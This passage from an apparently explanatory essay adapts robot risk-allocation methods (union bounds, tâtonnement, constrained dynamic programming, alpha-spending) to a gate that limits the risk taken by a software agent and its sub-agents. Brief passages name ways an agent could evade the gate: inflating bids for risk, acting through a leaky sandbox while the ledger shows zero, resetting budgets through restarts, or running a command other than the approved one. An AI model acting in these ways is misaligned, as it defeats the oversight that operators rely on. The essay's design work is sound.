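Here cᵢ is how much one more metre of margin at step i worsens the plan, and φ(zᵢ) is the height of the standard bell curve at the edge of the margin. The curve flattens toward zero far from the centre, so the benefit is very large when the allowance is tiny and shrinks as the allowance grows. Every step where extra margin worsens the plan should therefore get at least a little risk.

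Suppose a car with a 1% risk budget drives along two straights and around a corner, and each standard deviation of margin adds 0.1 seconds on a straight and 1 second at the corner. Under an even split, the margins add 3.26 seconds. The rule gives the corner 0.86% and each straight 0.07%, which reduces the total to 3.02 seconds. Iterative Risk Allocation would miss this 7% saving. The car's path touches the margin at all three places, so the algorithm would find no unused allowance and stop at the even split.

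Keeping a margin at the corner has ten times the cost, and the corner's risk allowance is about 13 times as large. At small risks, the best allowance is roughly proportional to the cost of each extra standard deviation of distance, and somewhat more than proportional when the costs are very unequal.

The common benefit b, known as the Lagrange multiplier of the budget constraint, measures how much a small increase in the risk budget would improve the plan. In the car example, raising the budget from 1% to 1.1% would save about 0.04 seconds. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, derive the rule from general optimality conditions. They also prove that the lowest achievable objective value, such as travel time, is a convex function of the budget, so each further unit of risk reduces it by less than the one before. Without obstacles, and with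 a budget of at most 50%, the whole problem is also convex, so a standard solver can find the path and the best allowances together, as it does in the planner by Ono and colleagues.

A budget fixes the amount of risk, while the weight the planner gives to risk varies with the situation. A penalty for violations fixes that weight instead, so the amount of risk varies. Ono and colleagues gave a simplified vehicle a fixed penalty for hitting the obstacle and again placed the obstacle at random 100 times. With a penalty of 100, the chance of failure ranged from 0.9% to 12% across the placements. With a penalty of 10, it ranged from 9.6% to 100%, because some of the planned paths went straight through the obstacle.

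### Actions that can't be made gradually safer

The equal-benefit rule assumes that a planner can trade distance for risk in small amounts, which even a robot can't always do. In an indoor test by Ono and colleagues, a vehicle could go through a narrow gap or take a detour. With a 10% risk budget, the planner chose the gap, at a cost of 1.21. With 1%, the gap was too risky, so the planner chose the detour and the cost tripled to 3.64. Cutting the budget further to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84, because the planner kept the detour and just widened the margins along it.

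Most of a software agent's risky actions resemble the choice between the gap and the detour, so a gate can decide them with a threshold on the hours saved per percentage point of risk. Suppose migrating a live customer table carries a 0.5% risk and saves an engineer 20 hours of work, or 40 hours per point. Deleting old logs carries a 0.2% risk and saves half an hour, or 2.5 hours per point. With a threshold of 10 hours per point, the gate would approve the migration and refuse the deletion.

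This is only approximately optimal, because indivisible actions rarely fill a budget exactly, and a combination of smaller actions can sometimes be worth more than the single action with the best ratio. The gate also has to set a minimum ratio of value to risk before the agent's later requests are known. Robot planners avoid that problem because the whole course is known when they divide the budget.

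### A market for several agents

If several vehicles share a budget, a central planner can divide it among them with the same rule, but it has to solve all their planning problems at once. Ono and Williams split up the work by having a coordinating program set a price per unit of risk. Each vehicle then calculates the amount of risk that minimises its own cost plus the payment for that risk, which exists only in the calculation. If these amounts add up to more than the budget, the program raises the price, and if they add up to less, it lowers it. When the total equals the budget, every vehicle's benefit per unit of extra risk equals the price, and the division is optimal for the whole group. Economists call this procedure tâtonnement, French for "groping".

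In one example, two aircraft fight a forest fire: a water tanker and a reconnaissance plane. Both work better at low altitude, where a crash is more likely, and the chance of losing either one must stay below 0.1%. In the simulation, the penalty for extra altitude over the fire was 100 times as large for the tanker as for the reconnaissance plane. The tanker received 99.2% of this risk budget and used 99.9% of its share in the two steps above the fire. The total penalty was within 0.01% of a central planner's.

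In Ono and Williams's *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (2009), the central planner took 318.5 seconds of computing time on average with eight agents, and the market took 37.5. The market was that fast only because they adjusted the price with Brent's method, an efficient root-finding algorithm. When they changed the price in proportion to the excess demand, the market took 797.8 seconds.

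The method assumes that each agent reports its true demand and doesn't try to influence the price. This is a safe assumption for path planners that run the prescribed calculation, but it might not hold for language-model agents that bid for risk by describing how important their own tasks are.

### Choosing the steering along with the split

A vehicle that corrects its course strongly strays less from its planned path, so it needs smaller margins. Later planners therefore optimise the corrections as well as the risk allowances. For instance, covariance steering plans the spread of the vehicle's possible positions along with the average path. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras combined it with optimal risk allocation in 2021.

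Choosing the allowances and corrections together is difficult because the planner then controls both factors of the margin, σᵢ × z(δᵢ). Their product isn't convex, though each factor is manageable when the other is fixed. Planners commonly alternate, improving the allowances with the corrections fixed and then the reverse. According to Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, this approach isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum.

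Barbosa and Löfberg's planner picks one correction rule from a fixed menu, 125 in the experiment, while optimising the risk allowances and the path at the same time. They replace the Gaussian formula with a cautious approximation so that standard solvers can handle the problem well. The planner repeats the calculation at every time step as the vehicle moves. In a simulation with one obstacle, their fastest version took 0.35 seconds per decision on average, compared with 224 seconds for trying all 125 rules one by one. They didn't include an even split in the comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the uneven one gained.

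Their planner also combines a budget with a penalty. It caps the total risk allowance at 15% and adds a penalty for each unit of allowance to the objective it minimizes. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 10, the vehicle took a longer path, farther from the obstacle. With only a budget, the planner will use the whole allowance even when the last part barely improves the plan, and the penalty discourages this.

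### Why an equal split can also be "best"

The gains from an uneven split seem to contradict Li's result that, for a fixed total, equal allowances give the tightest product bound. If a plan has two steps with allowances a and b, the chance that both stay clean is at least (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b) + ab. Since a + b is fixed, the bound is highest when ab is largest, which happens when a equals b. Li proves the result for more steps using the fact that log(1 − x) is concave.

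Li's equal split maximises the guaranteed chance of a clean episode, whereas robot planners minimise the cost of the plan while keeping that guarantee above a set level. The equal split improves the guarantee only slightly. In the car example, moving from the equal split to the best uneven one raises the certified risk from 0.9967% to 0.9988%, still within the 1% budget, and cuts the time lost to the margins by 7%. Li's result also applies only to the product bound, since the union bound is the same for every split with the same total. Li notes that when some steps are much harder than others, giving those steps more of the budget may work better in practice.

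Li also compared splits on the two-stage analysis of network traffic. With a 5% total budget, an equal split led to errors in 3.3% of cases, compared with 3.9% and 4.1% when one stage or the other received 70% of the budget. With a 10% budget, the error rate was 7.7% for both the equal split and one of the uneven splits, and 8.2% for the other uneven split. These figures measure errors, not how useful the output was. In the obstacle test by Ono and colleagues, the equal split also failed less often (0.022% against 0.95%), but its paths were less efficient every time.

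## How should the budget change as the episode unfolds?

Since a software agent chooses its steps as it goes, the gate has to track the remaining budget, which is the risk still allowed after the steps the agent has already taken.

Suppose the software agent has a budget of 1%, and its first risky step, a change to a customer table, carries a risk of 0.4%. If the step goes well, the agent should not get the 0.4% back, even though the danger has passed. It has 0.6% left for the rest of the episode.

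An agent that completes a step without a violation should get back almost none of the risk allotted to that step. If the budget permits violations in 100 of 10,000 episodes (1%) and the first step causes 40 of them (0.4%), then 9,960 episodes are still clean after that step, and 60 of those may still go wrong. The agent's remaining budget is therefore 60/9,960, or about 0.602%, which is barely more than the 0.6% left by subtracting the first step's share.

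The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let r be the risk of the step, and x the risk of everything after it, given that the step did no harm. A violation happens at the step with probability r, or later with probability (1 − r)x. The two together may not exceed δ:

r + (1 − r)x ≤ δ, and therefore x ≤ (δ − r)/(1 − r)

With δ = 0.01 and r = 0.004, this gives 0.006/0.996, or 0.602%. Subtraction alone would give 0.6%, so surviving the step adds only 0.0024 percentage points to the remaining budget. The increase is small because survival was the expected outcome. Out of 10,000 episodes, 9,960 survive the step and share the 60 violations still available, so each episode's share hardly changes.

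Applying the formula after every step gives the product bound again, which barely differs from the sum at small budgets, so a gate can simply subtract. (Refunds do matter for very large budgets. With a budget of 50%, the allowances of many small steps could add up to 69%.)

If the gate returned the full 0.4% after every clean step, the budget would once again limit only the risk of each single step. The agent could take a 0.4% risk at all 300 steps, and the episode's risk would be 70%.

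News about the steps ahead, such as confirmation that the agent is working on the test copy, can free much more than survival does.

Once a violation has happened, the budget no longer limits anything. The operator needs a separate rule for that case, and the simplest is to stop the run.

### Every run, or the average run?

Suppose the agent starts by looking for a recent backup, which is harmless. In 90% of episodes it finds one, and the rest of the job carries a 0.2% risk. In the other 10% there is no backup, and the rest of the job carries an 8.2% risk. The episode's risk, judged at the start, is:

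0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 0.18% + 0.82% = 1%

The plan meets the budget exactly. The agent has now checked and found no backup. Should the gate let it continue and take the 8.2% risk?

One can argue that the gate should let an episode continue without a backup. The company agreed to accept lost records in 1% of episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, this plan loses records in ten, about two with a backup and eight without. If the gate stops every episode that has no backup, the overall risk drops to 0.18%, but the company gives up a tenth of its jobs to avoid a risk it had agreed to accept.

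On the other side, the company now knows that this episode carries an 8.2% risk. If the episode had started in this state, the same gate with the same budget would have blocked the plan. The customers whose records are at stake gain nothing from the low risk of other episodes. The plan's overall risk also depends on how often backups are missing, and it rises to 1.8% if they are missing in 20% of episodes instead of 10%. A 1% limit on every path, meaning every possible course of the episode, keeps the overall risk within 1% however often backups are missing.

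A limit on average risk allows more risk in the bad branch as that branch becomes rarer. If only one episode in 100 lacks a backup, that episode may carry a risk of 80.2%. If fewer than about one in 125 episodes lack a backup, the average limit does not restrict the risk in those episodes at all.

For a software agent, the limit on every path seems better than the average limit, because a running total like Wang's can enforce it without the branch probabilities, which nobody knows well. The drawback is that the agent has to stop or find a safer method in some episodes that an average limit would let it finish.

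The operator also has to apply the 1% limit consistently, either to the average across episodes or to each episode. Suppose the gate permits a risk of 8.2% without a backup because the average is still 1%, but also lets agents with a backup take up to 1% because that is the budget. The overall risk could then reach 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1.72%. An agent with a backup seems to have 0.8 points left over, but the episodes without a backup have already used them.

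### Haviv's objection and the replies to it

In a Markov decision process, chance and the agent's actions together determine the next state. Planners usually rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the best plan from the start is also the best plan from any state it leads to. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that this principle can fail when the plan must keep an average within a limit.

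*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses Haviv's example, in which a process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. This limit applies to a share of time rather than the probability of a violation, but both average over branches in the same way. With probability one half, the process enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state with two options. Option A earns $10 per period with 5% of the time in bad states, and option B earns $20 with 10%.

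Judged from the start of the episode, only option A is allowed, because it brings the average to exactly 12.5%, while option B brings it to 15%. But a planner that started at the choice would take option B, which earns twice as much and is well within the limit. Haviv's planner has to take option A and earn half as much because of a region it can no longer enter.

Chong and colleagues reply that Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. The limit for a branch is whatever the other branches leave over, divided by the probability of reaching this one:

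branch limit = (overall limit − contribution of the other branches) / probability of this branch

In Haviv's example, the adjusted limit is (12.5% − 10%)/0.5 = 5%, so option A is correct. For the software agent without a backup, it is (1% − 0.18%)/0.1 = 8.2%. Chong and colleagues prove that the original plan is still best at the later state under this adjusted limit.

They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and give their own example. Someone wants to keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%. Without a lottery win, saving keeps it at 20%. If the chance of winning is 1%, the formula gives a limit of 1,020% after a win, so the winner may squander everything. The limit is loose only because winning is rare. This objection, known as time inconsistency, is that a decision should not depend on scenarios the planner already knows can't happen any more.

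Haviv prefers a sample-path limit, which must hold with probability one instead of on average. This would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had already compared the two kinds of limit and found that they often permit different plans. Sample-path limits needn't be hard to compute with. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, shows that a problem whose limit on total loss must hold almost surely can be turned into a standard decision process. For a risk budget, the natural way to do this is to include the remaining budget in the agent's state. Two runs with the same database and the same remaining budget then get the same decision, whatever happened earlier.

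But a sample-path limit may be impossible to meet, as in Haviv's own example, where half of all runs enter the region with 20% risk whatever the planner does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only the risk that decisions can affect. Here, that means leaving out that region and applying the 12.5% limit to the two options. Option B is then allowed whether it is judged at the start or at the choice, but the overall average risk is 15%, more than the operator wanted. A company that cares about lost records has to count the unavoidable losses too. If those alone exceed the budget, it should either raise the budget or not start the job.

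A software agent is better off than Haviv's process because it can usually stop. If there is no backup, for example, it can pause and ask someone to make one. But some jobs are dangerous to abandon halfway, such as migrating a table. Before approving the first step of such a job, the gate should check that the remaining budget covers finishing or undoing it.

Another option is to limit the future risk to 1% at every state. This is sound for a plan that never changes, because the limit applies at the start, when all the risk is still ahead. But if the agent replans after every step, it can use up the 1% right away and get a new 1% with the next plan. Barbosa and Löfberg's planner has this weakness because its cap applies only to the stretch ahead covered by the current plan, so it doesn't limit the risk of the whole trip.

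### One price for every violation

Many planners for decision processes use dynamic programming, which finds the best action for every possible state at the last step, uses those results to find the best actions at the step before, and continues back to the start. At each step it averages over what might happen next, so it needs quantities that it can add over steps and average over branches.

A backward calculation doesn't work for a hard limit on the episode's risk. Wang and Gros (2022) explain why by writing the limit as a penalty that is zero if the mission is at least 99% safe and infinite otherwise. In the backup example, the branches are 99.8% and 91.8% safe. Weighted by their probabilities, they average 99%, so the plan gets no penalty. A backward calculation would score each branch separately and give the second an infinite penalty. The calculation does work if the penalty is linear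 in safety, because averaging the penalties then gives the same result as applying the penalty to the average safety.

For a hard limit, Wang and Gros enlarge the planner's state to include, for every original state, the probability that a run gets there without a violation. This gives an exact solution, but only because each decision takes into account the branches that did not happen, which Haviv objected to. The method is also very demanding, because the planner's state now includes a whole function. They work through it only for a two-step toy problem.

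*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) uses an approximation that is much easier to compute. It first limits the expected number of violations, which by the union bound is never less than the probability of one or more violations. The expected number is a sum over steps, which is the form dynamic programming requires.

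They then put a price λ on each violation. This is the Lagrange multiplier of the risk budget, which in the market for several agents was the price per unit of risk. For a given λ, the planner computes the lowest expected cost from state x at step k onward:

Jₖ(x) = min over actions u of { gₖ(x, u) + λIₖ(x) + average of Jₖ₊₁ over the next states }

Here gₖ is the ordinary cost of the step, such as fuel, and Iₖ(x) is 1 if x is a violation and 0 otherwise. A second backward calculation gives the risk-to-go, which is the expected number of violations from x onward under the resulting plan:

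rₖ(x) = Iₖ(x) + average of rₖ₊₁ over the next states

The planner compares the risk-to-go at the start with δ. It raises λ if the risk is too high, lowers λ if the risk is well below δ, and repeats both calculations. Raising λ never increases the risk, so a root-finding method can find the right value, typically within 10 to 30 rounds. The planner thus chooses the penalty λ to fit the risk budget, instead of relying on a designer's guess. Before this search, it checks whether the safest possible plan fits the budget.

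The multiplier on risk is the same at every step and in every branch. If it were 200 hours of work per violation, an 8.2% risk would count as 16.4 hours, and the planner would approve a migration without a backup whenever skipping the backup saved more than that. Once the planner has set the multiplier, each decision depends only on the current state and what may follow, not on the risk a run has already taken. This partly answers Haviv. Chong and colleagues likewise prove that the same multiplier remains valid at every state the plan reaches, even though the adjusted limit differs from branch to branch. But the multiplier controls only the average risk and doesn't cap the risk of any single run.

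Counting violations also has an advantage over a strict chance constraint because the penalty still applies after the first violation, so the agent keeps trying to avoid a second one.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on simulated Mars landings. Operators of the Mars Exploration Rovers had managed landing risk by hand. Before atmospheric entry, they checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity to decide whether to correct the course. In the simulation, a lander could adjust its predicted landing point three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, with a random error each time. The terrain was a real area of Mars, 2 kilometres on each side, divided into four million squares. The plan had to avoid rocks and steep slopes while minimising the distance a rover would then have to drive to visit its science targets.

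| Risk budget | Risk of the plan | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

Cutting the risk budget to a hundredth of its size added less than eight metres of driving. With the 0.1% budget, the plan used only a sixth of the permitted risk. As the penalty on risk rose, the best landing point jumped from one science target to another with fewer obstacles nearby, and no penalty produced a plan with a risk in between. This is the same kind of choice as the one between the gap and the detour. In 40 runs with the 0.1% budget and random science targets, planning took about three minutes on average.

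The union bound wasted little in a separate test of path planning over 50 steps. With budgets of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the plans by Ono and colleagues failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of 10,000 simulations. (The last figure represents only about six failures, so it is imprecise.)

A limit on every path would also make little sense for the Mars landing. If a gust carries the lander over a field of rocks after the first correction, its remaining risk may be far above 1%, but it still has to land. The operators can only limit the average risk across paths, and they have to do so before entry.

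### Passing the limit down a tree of beliefs

Ono and colleagues assume that the planner always knows the current state. A software agent may not know whether a table is live or a test copy. It has a belief, a set of probabilities for the possible states, that it updates with each new observation. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) present RAO\*, a search algorithm for such problems.

The algorithm builds a tree. From the current belief, it considers each possible action, then each observation that might follow, and then the belief that the observation would lead to. For every belief b it tracks the execution risk, which is the probability of a violation from there to the end of the plan:

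er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ P(o) × er(bₒ)

Here r(b) is the probability that the agent is in violation at belief b. The sum is over the possible observations o, P(o) is the probability of observing o given no violation so far, and bₒ is the belief after observing o.

Setting er(b) to be at most δ and solving for one branch gives the limit that the search can pass down to it:

limit for branch o′ = [(δ − r(b))/(1 − r(b)) − Σ P(o) × er(bₒ) over the other branches] / P(o′)

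The expression (δ − r)/(1 − r) is the budget that remains after surviving the current step, and the rest of the formula is Chong and colleagues' adjustment for other branches. Suppose the software agent takes a step with a 0.4% risk and then looks for a backup. The budget passed on is 0.602%. The branch with a backup uses 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.18%, which leaves 0.422% for the branch without one. Dividing by that branch's probability of 0.1 gives a limit of 4.2%. The search would reject the plan with an 8.2% risk, but it would still allow a 4.2% risk in a run without a backup, because its limit is an average over branches.

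Checking the whole tree is usually impossible, so RAO\* estimates optimistically how useful each branch could be and how low its risk could be. It discards a branch if even the optimistic risk estimate is above the limit. According to Santana and colleagues, a completed search finds the best plan among those that choose a definite action at every belief up to a fixed horizon. They tested RAO\* on restoring a power supply and on planning for autonomous science agents.

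But stopping the search early is dangerous. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) notes that an action can survive pruning and still break the limit, because an optimistic estimate can prove that a branch is too risky but not that it is safe enough. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. When the search stops, the best plan so far has an estimated risk of 1/4, but only because the search has not yet explored a branch whose risk it underestimates. The paper's algorithm instead starts with an upper bound of 100% on the risk and lowers it only as it finds enough good outcomes. A gate that has to decide before a deadline should also use an upper bound.

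The dependence between branches also limits the size of problem that planners can solve. Ayton and Williams (2018) explain in *Vulcan* that the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the plan. Earlier algorithms therefore needed strong heuristics or could only handle problems with up to millions of states. A coding agent with a file system and a command line faces far more states. Planners for vehicles can do part of the work in advance. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* describes an iterative version of RAO\* that prepares a library of manoeuvres and looks up suitable ones as the surrounding traffic changes.

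### Replanning without losing the guarantee

Suppose the agent has a plan that is 99% safe and wants to change it halfway through. Requiring the new plan to be 99% safe as well may be too strict after bad luck, because no such plan may exist, and too lax after good luck, as in the case that led to 1.72%.

Wang and Gros (2021) answer this with a conservation result. They define the remaining safety as the probability of getting from the current state to the end without a violation. Under a fixed plan, it goes up or down in each run, but its average over all runs stays the same if runs with a violation count as zero. In the backup example, it starts at 99%. After the search for a backup, it is 99.8% with 90% probability and 91.8% with 10% probability, so the average is still 99%.

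The proof splits a clean episode at step k. For each state the agent could be in at that point, it multiplies the probability of getting there cleanly by the probability of staying clean afterwards. These products sum to the probability that the whole episode is clean, whichever step is chosen for the split. The remaining-budget formula is a special case. After a step with a 0.4% risk, 99.6% of runs are still clean. For 99% of all runs to finish clean, the runs that are still clean must stay so with probability 0.99/0.996 = 99.398%, which leaves a risk of 0.602%.

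The rule for replanning compares the new plan with the old one from the current state onward. At step k, the new plan must be at least γₖ times as safe as the old plan would be from there, where the discount factor γₖ is a number up to 1. If the first plan has safety S₀, the whole mission is then safe with probability at least:

S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_{N−1}

When every γ equals 1, replanning never reduces the guarantee. The planner also can't get stuck, because the old plan always meets the condition. In the backup example, an agent without a backup can keep its 8.2% risk but can't increase it, and an agent with a backup has to stay at 0.2%.

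A factor below 1 lets the planner give up some safety for a better result, but the losses compound with each replanning. Wang and Gros tested the rule on a simple simulated system with 11 steps. They required the first plan to be at least 98% safe and applied a factor of 0.99 at each of ten replannings, so the guaranteed probability of safety was 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰ = 88.63%. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% were safe, so the controller used about 1% of the permitted risk. They explain that their method, which plans for a large sample of possible disturbances, is very cautious.

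Over 300 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 at each replanning would reduce the safety guarantee to about 5%. If the software agent's first plan is 99.5% safe and the company requires 99%, an even split lets each of the 299 replannings give up only about 0.0017% of the remaining safety. This allowed loss is itself a budget, and splitting it evenly is wasteful here too. It would be better to keep most factors at 1 and save the loss for the few replannings that greatly improve the plan.

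The rule requires a complete plan and an estimate of how safe that plan is from the current state. Wang and Gros get that estimate by simulating the rest of the mission many times. A language-model agent rarely has such a detailed plan, and a company can't easily simulate its production systems and their users. A running total requires less, since the gate only has to estimate the risk of the next step.

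### Should leftover budget lapse?

A running total creates its own incentive near the end of an episode. Suppose the agent has 0.5% risk left in its budget, and there is a 50% chance that the migration from the earlier example (0.5% risk, 20 hours saved) is still to come. Deleting the old logs now (0.2% risk, half an hour saved) would leave too little for the migration. A gate that plans ahead refuses the deletion, because deleting the logs would lose 10 hours on average.

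At the last step, no migration can follow, so the unused budget has no other use. A gate designed only to get the most work out of the budget therefore approves deleting the logs, even though the risk is the same as before. Taking a 0.2% risk for half an hour is only worthwhile if a violation would be less bad than losing 250 hours of work, and losing customer records for good would almost certainly be worse.

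An agent should not try to use its whole risk budget. The company said it would accept up to 1%, but it would still prefer less. Unused budget also protects against errors in the risk estimates. If the true risks are twice the estimates, an agent that has used half its budget is still within the limit, while one that has used all of it is at 2%.

Unused budget at the end of an episode doesn't make a poor action any better. But if the company chose 1% by weighing the value of the work against the harm, a gate that leaves most of the budget unused may be blocking jobs the company wants done. That is a reason to approve more of the valuable actions throughout the episode.

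Letting leftover budget lapse is therefore sensible, but it gives the agent an incentive to use up the budget before the end. So the gate must also require a minimum benefit per unit of risk, and this minimum must not fall as the end approaches. The earlier threshold of 10 hours per percentage point, for example, would rule out deleting the logs at any step. The constant weight that Ono and colleagues put on risk has the same effect as long as the budget is tight enough to keep the weight above zero. The penalty that Barbosa and Löfberg add to their cap works even when the budget isn't tight.

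Carrying leftover budget into the next episode would remove the rush to use it before the current one ends, but it would also remove the 1% limit on each episode. After ten episodes that each left 0.6% unused, the agent could take a 7% risk in the eleventh. The average risk over the eleven episodes would still be within 1%, but the customers affected by the last one would be in the same position as those whose records had no backup.

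## How can a budget be spent when the length of the run is unknown?

An even split divides the risk budget by the number of steps, N. Robot planners usually know N because they fix the number of control moves before the vehicle starts. A language-model agent doesn't know N in advance because it changes its plan when a test fails, retries commands that time out, and starts sub-agents, which are other agents that do part of the job.

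Forecasts made before the run are poor. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each. The researchers measured tokens rather than steps, but the two tend to rise together. On average, the run that used the most tokens on a problem used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and the gap reached up to 30 times. The models' predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with their actual use, and every model tended to guess too low.

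Guessing the length of the run causes problems if the guess is too low or too high. If the company expects 100 steps, each gets 0.01% of risk, and a run of 300 steps may have nothing left for the last 200. If it expects 3,000, each step gets 0.00033%, and the same run leaves at least 90% of the budget unused.

### Spending schedules

Statisticians have the same problem in clinical trials. Researchers look at the data several times while a trial is running, and each look is another chance to conclude wrongly that a useless drug works. They want to keep the probability of ever making that mistake below, say, 5%. Each look corresponds to an agent's step, and the false conclusion corresponds to a violation.

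Earlier methods required the number of looks in advance. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, point out that this number can change, for example when patients enrol slowly and the trial has to run longer. They fix a curve α\*(t) instead, which gives the amount of error the trial may have spent by time t. Time runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and α\*(1) is the whole budget. Each look may spend whatever the curve has released since the last one:

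allowance at look i = α\*(tᵢ) − α\*(tᵢ₋₁)

These differences add up to α\*(1) no matter how many looks there are. Researchers can choose the shape of the curve. With a 5% budget, one of Lan and DeMets's curves releases less than 0.6% by the halfway point, while another releases about 3.1%. According to *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025), trials with a single endpoint mostly use the first kind, which makes an early stop unlikely.

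A curve that saves most of the budget for the end of a run would suit a software agent that deploys its work last, but the gate can follow that curve only if the end time is known. An operator could set an end time by capping every run at eight hours, but most runs would then finish well before the cap, without using the budget saved for the end.

For a series with no known end, statisticians use an infinite list of allowances with a finite sum. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) credits this method, alpha-spending, to Foster and Stine (2008). Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026), in *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, discuss it for trials that new treatments can join at any time. One common schedule is:

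aᵢ = 6δ/(π²i²)

The constant comes from Euler's result that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6. Multiplying every term by 6/π² makes the sum 1, so the allowances add up to δ over infinitely many steps, and to less than δ in any run that stops. Khosravi and Huo (2026) use the same series in *Conformal Selective Acting* to divide an error budget among successive periods of a language model's deployment.

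Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use a simpler schedule, δ/[i(i+1)]. It adds up to δ because 1/[i(i+1)] equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so everything after the first term cancels. Yao and colleagues mention a slower decline, in proportion to i^−1.6. With a 1% budget, the schedules give:

| Schedule | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 300 | Share of the budget in the first ten steps |
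|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6δ/(π²i²) | 0.61% | 0.0061% | 0.000061% | 0.0000068% | 94% |
| δ/[i(i+1)] | 0.50% | 0.0091% | 0.000099% | 0.000011% | 91% |
| Proportional to i^−1.6 | 0.44% | 0.011% | 0.00028% | 0.000048% | 82% |
| Even split over 300 steps | 0.0033% | 0.0033% | 0.0033% | 0.0033% | 3.3% |

### Why late steps starve

The first schedule allocates nearly all of the budget to the opening steps, but the consequential actions often come late. The second step gets just 0.15%, and all the steps after the hundredth, however many there are, share 0.006%. The gate could therefore approve the migration from the earlier example, with its 0.5% risk, only as the first step of the episode, before the agent had read any files.

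A schedule that shrinks the allowances more slowly helps only a little. If the allowances never increase, each of the first 100 is at least as large as the hundredth, so the hundredth can't exceed a hundredth of the budget, or 0.01%. Reserving a larger allowance for a later step requires knowing in advance which step will need it.

Statisticians call this problem alpha-death. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) explains that the allowances shrink towards zero until the tests hardly ever detect anything. Wu and colleagues quantified the problem for programs that modify themselves and adopt a change only after a test shows an improvement. Their budget limits the probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. With at most 512 observations, their test had a 28.7% chance of detecting a certain small improvement at an error level of 5%. At the level that δ/[i(i+1)]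 assigns to the tenth test, the chance was 4.6%, and no test at that level could have exceeded 14.6% with the same data.

A researcher can make up for a small allowance by collecting more data. An 80% chance of detection requires a sample only about 1.8 times as large at the tenth test's level as at 5%, based on a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple test. A software agent can sometimes do something similar, such as rehearsing a migration on a copy. But if the risk is still 0.5% after the rehearsal, the gate has to block the migration.

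Numbering only the steps that could do harm can give those steps larger shares of the budget. If ten of the software agent's 300 steps are risky, the tenth risky step gets 0.0061% instead of as little as 0.0000068%. Wu and colleagues similarly count only the tests that the program starts, not every change it considers. The count must also continue after a restart, because otherwise every crash would give the agent a new budget.

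Yao and colleagues build on ADDIS-Spending, which slows the count further. A test that comes out clearly for or clearly against a treatment doesn't advance the count, but in return every allowance is smaller by a constant factor. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, which an agent's steps are not.

All these schedules assign allowances by position, before anyone knows what each step will be. Under Wang's theorem, the gate can instead set each allowance when the request arrives, so it needs neither N nor a schedule.

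### Free work in a sandbox

Wang builds a complete scheme, Progressive Risk Vesting, on this theorem. It separates delegating work from delegating the right to act. An agent may start as many sub-agents as its computing budget allows. They begin in a sandbox, where external controls make the violation impossible, so their work there uses no risk budget. The gate deducts from the risk budget only when it grants an agent a permission, or approves an action, that could cause the violation. Wang calls this moment activation. The sub-agents therefore form a large tree of all the agents at work and a smaller tree of those with authority to act.

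Current products don't draw this line by default. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that one prompt can produce a tree of agents, and that a sub-agent gets every tool available to sub-agents unless the developer lists specific ones. The default limits are three layers of sub-agents and 20 running at once, with no cap on spending. If every agent started five others, the three layers would contain 155 sub-agents. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, sub-agents in its coding agent Codex inherit the user's sandbox policy. Codex allows one layer by default, and OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can lead to repeated rounds of delegation. These settings limit the size of the tree or what one agent can access, but they don't limit the probability of harm across the whole tree.

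What counts as a sandbox depends on which violations the company wants to prevent. If it fears only losing customer records, an agent may read them without the gate's approval, but if it also fears a leak, the agent needs approval to read them. In Wang's banking example, the sandbox includes drafting a transfer but not executing it.

The zero charge is correct only if the sandbox is sealed. If someone has left a working password for the live database in the supposedly sealed copy of the code, a sub-agent could delete records without any request to the gate. The ledger, which is the running account of charges, would still show zero, and the guarantee would not cover the deletion.

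### The gate, step by step

At the start of the episode, the whole risk budget is in escrow, an account that no agent can alter. The gate then works as follows:

1. Start the main agent and all its sub-agents with sandbox permissions only.
2. Take requests for activation one at a time, in a fixed order. The approved actions may later run in parallel, but two requests can't draw on the same part of the balance.
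3. Lock the details of the request, including the agent that made it, that agent's chain of parents and the exact action. An agent then can't get approval for one command and run another.
4. Apply the fixed rules, for instance on permitted destinations. If a rule forbids the request, refuse it or ask a human to narrow it.
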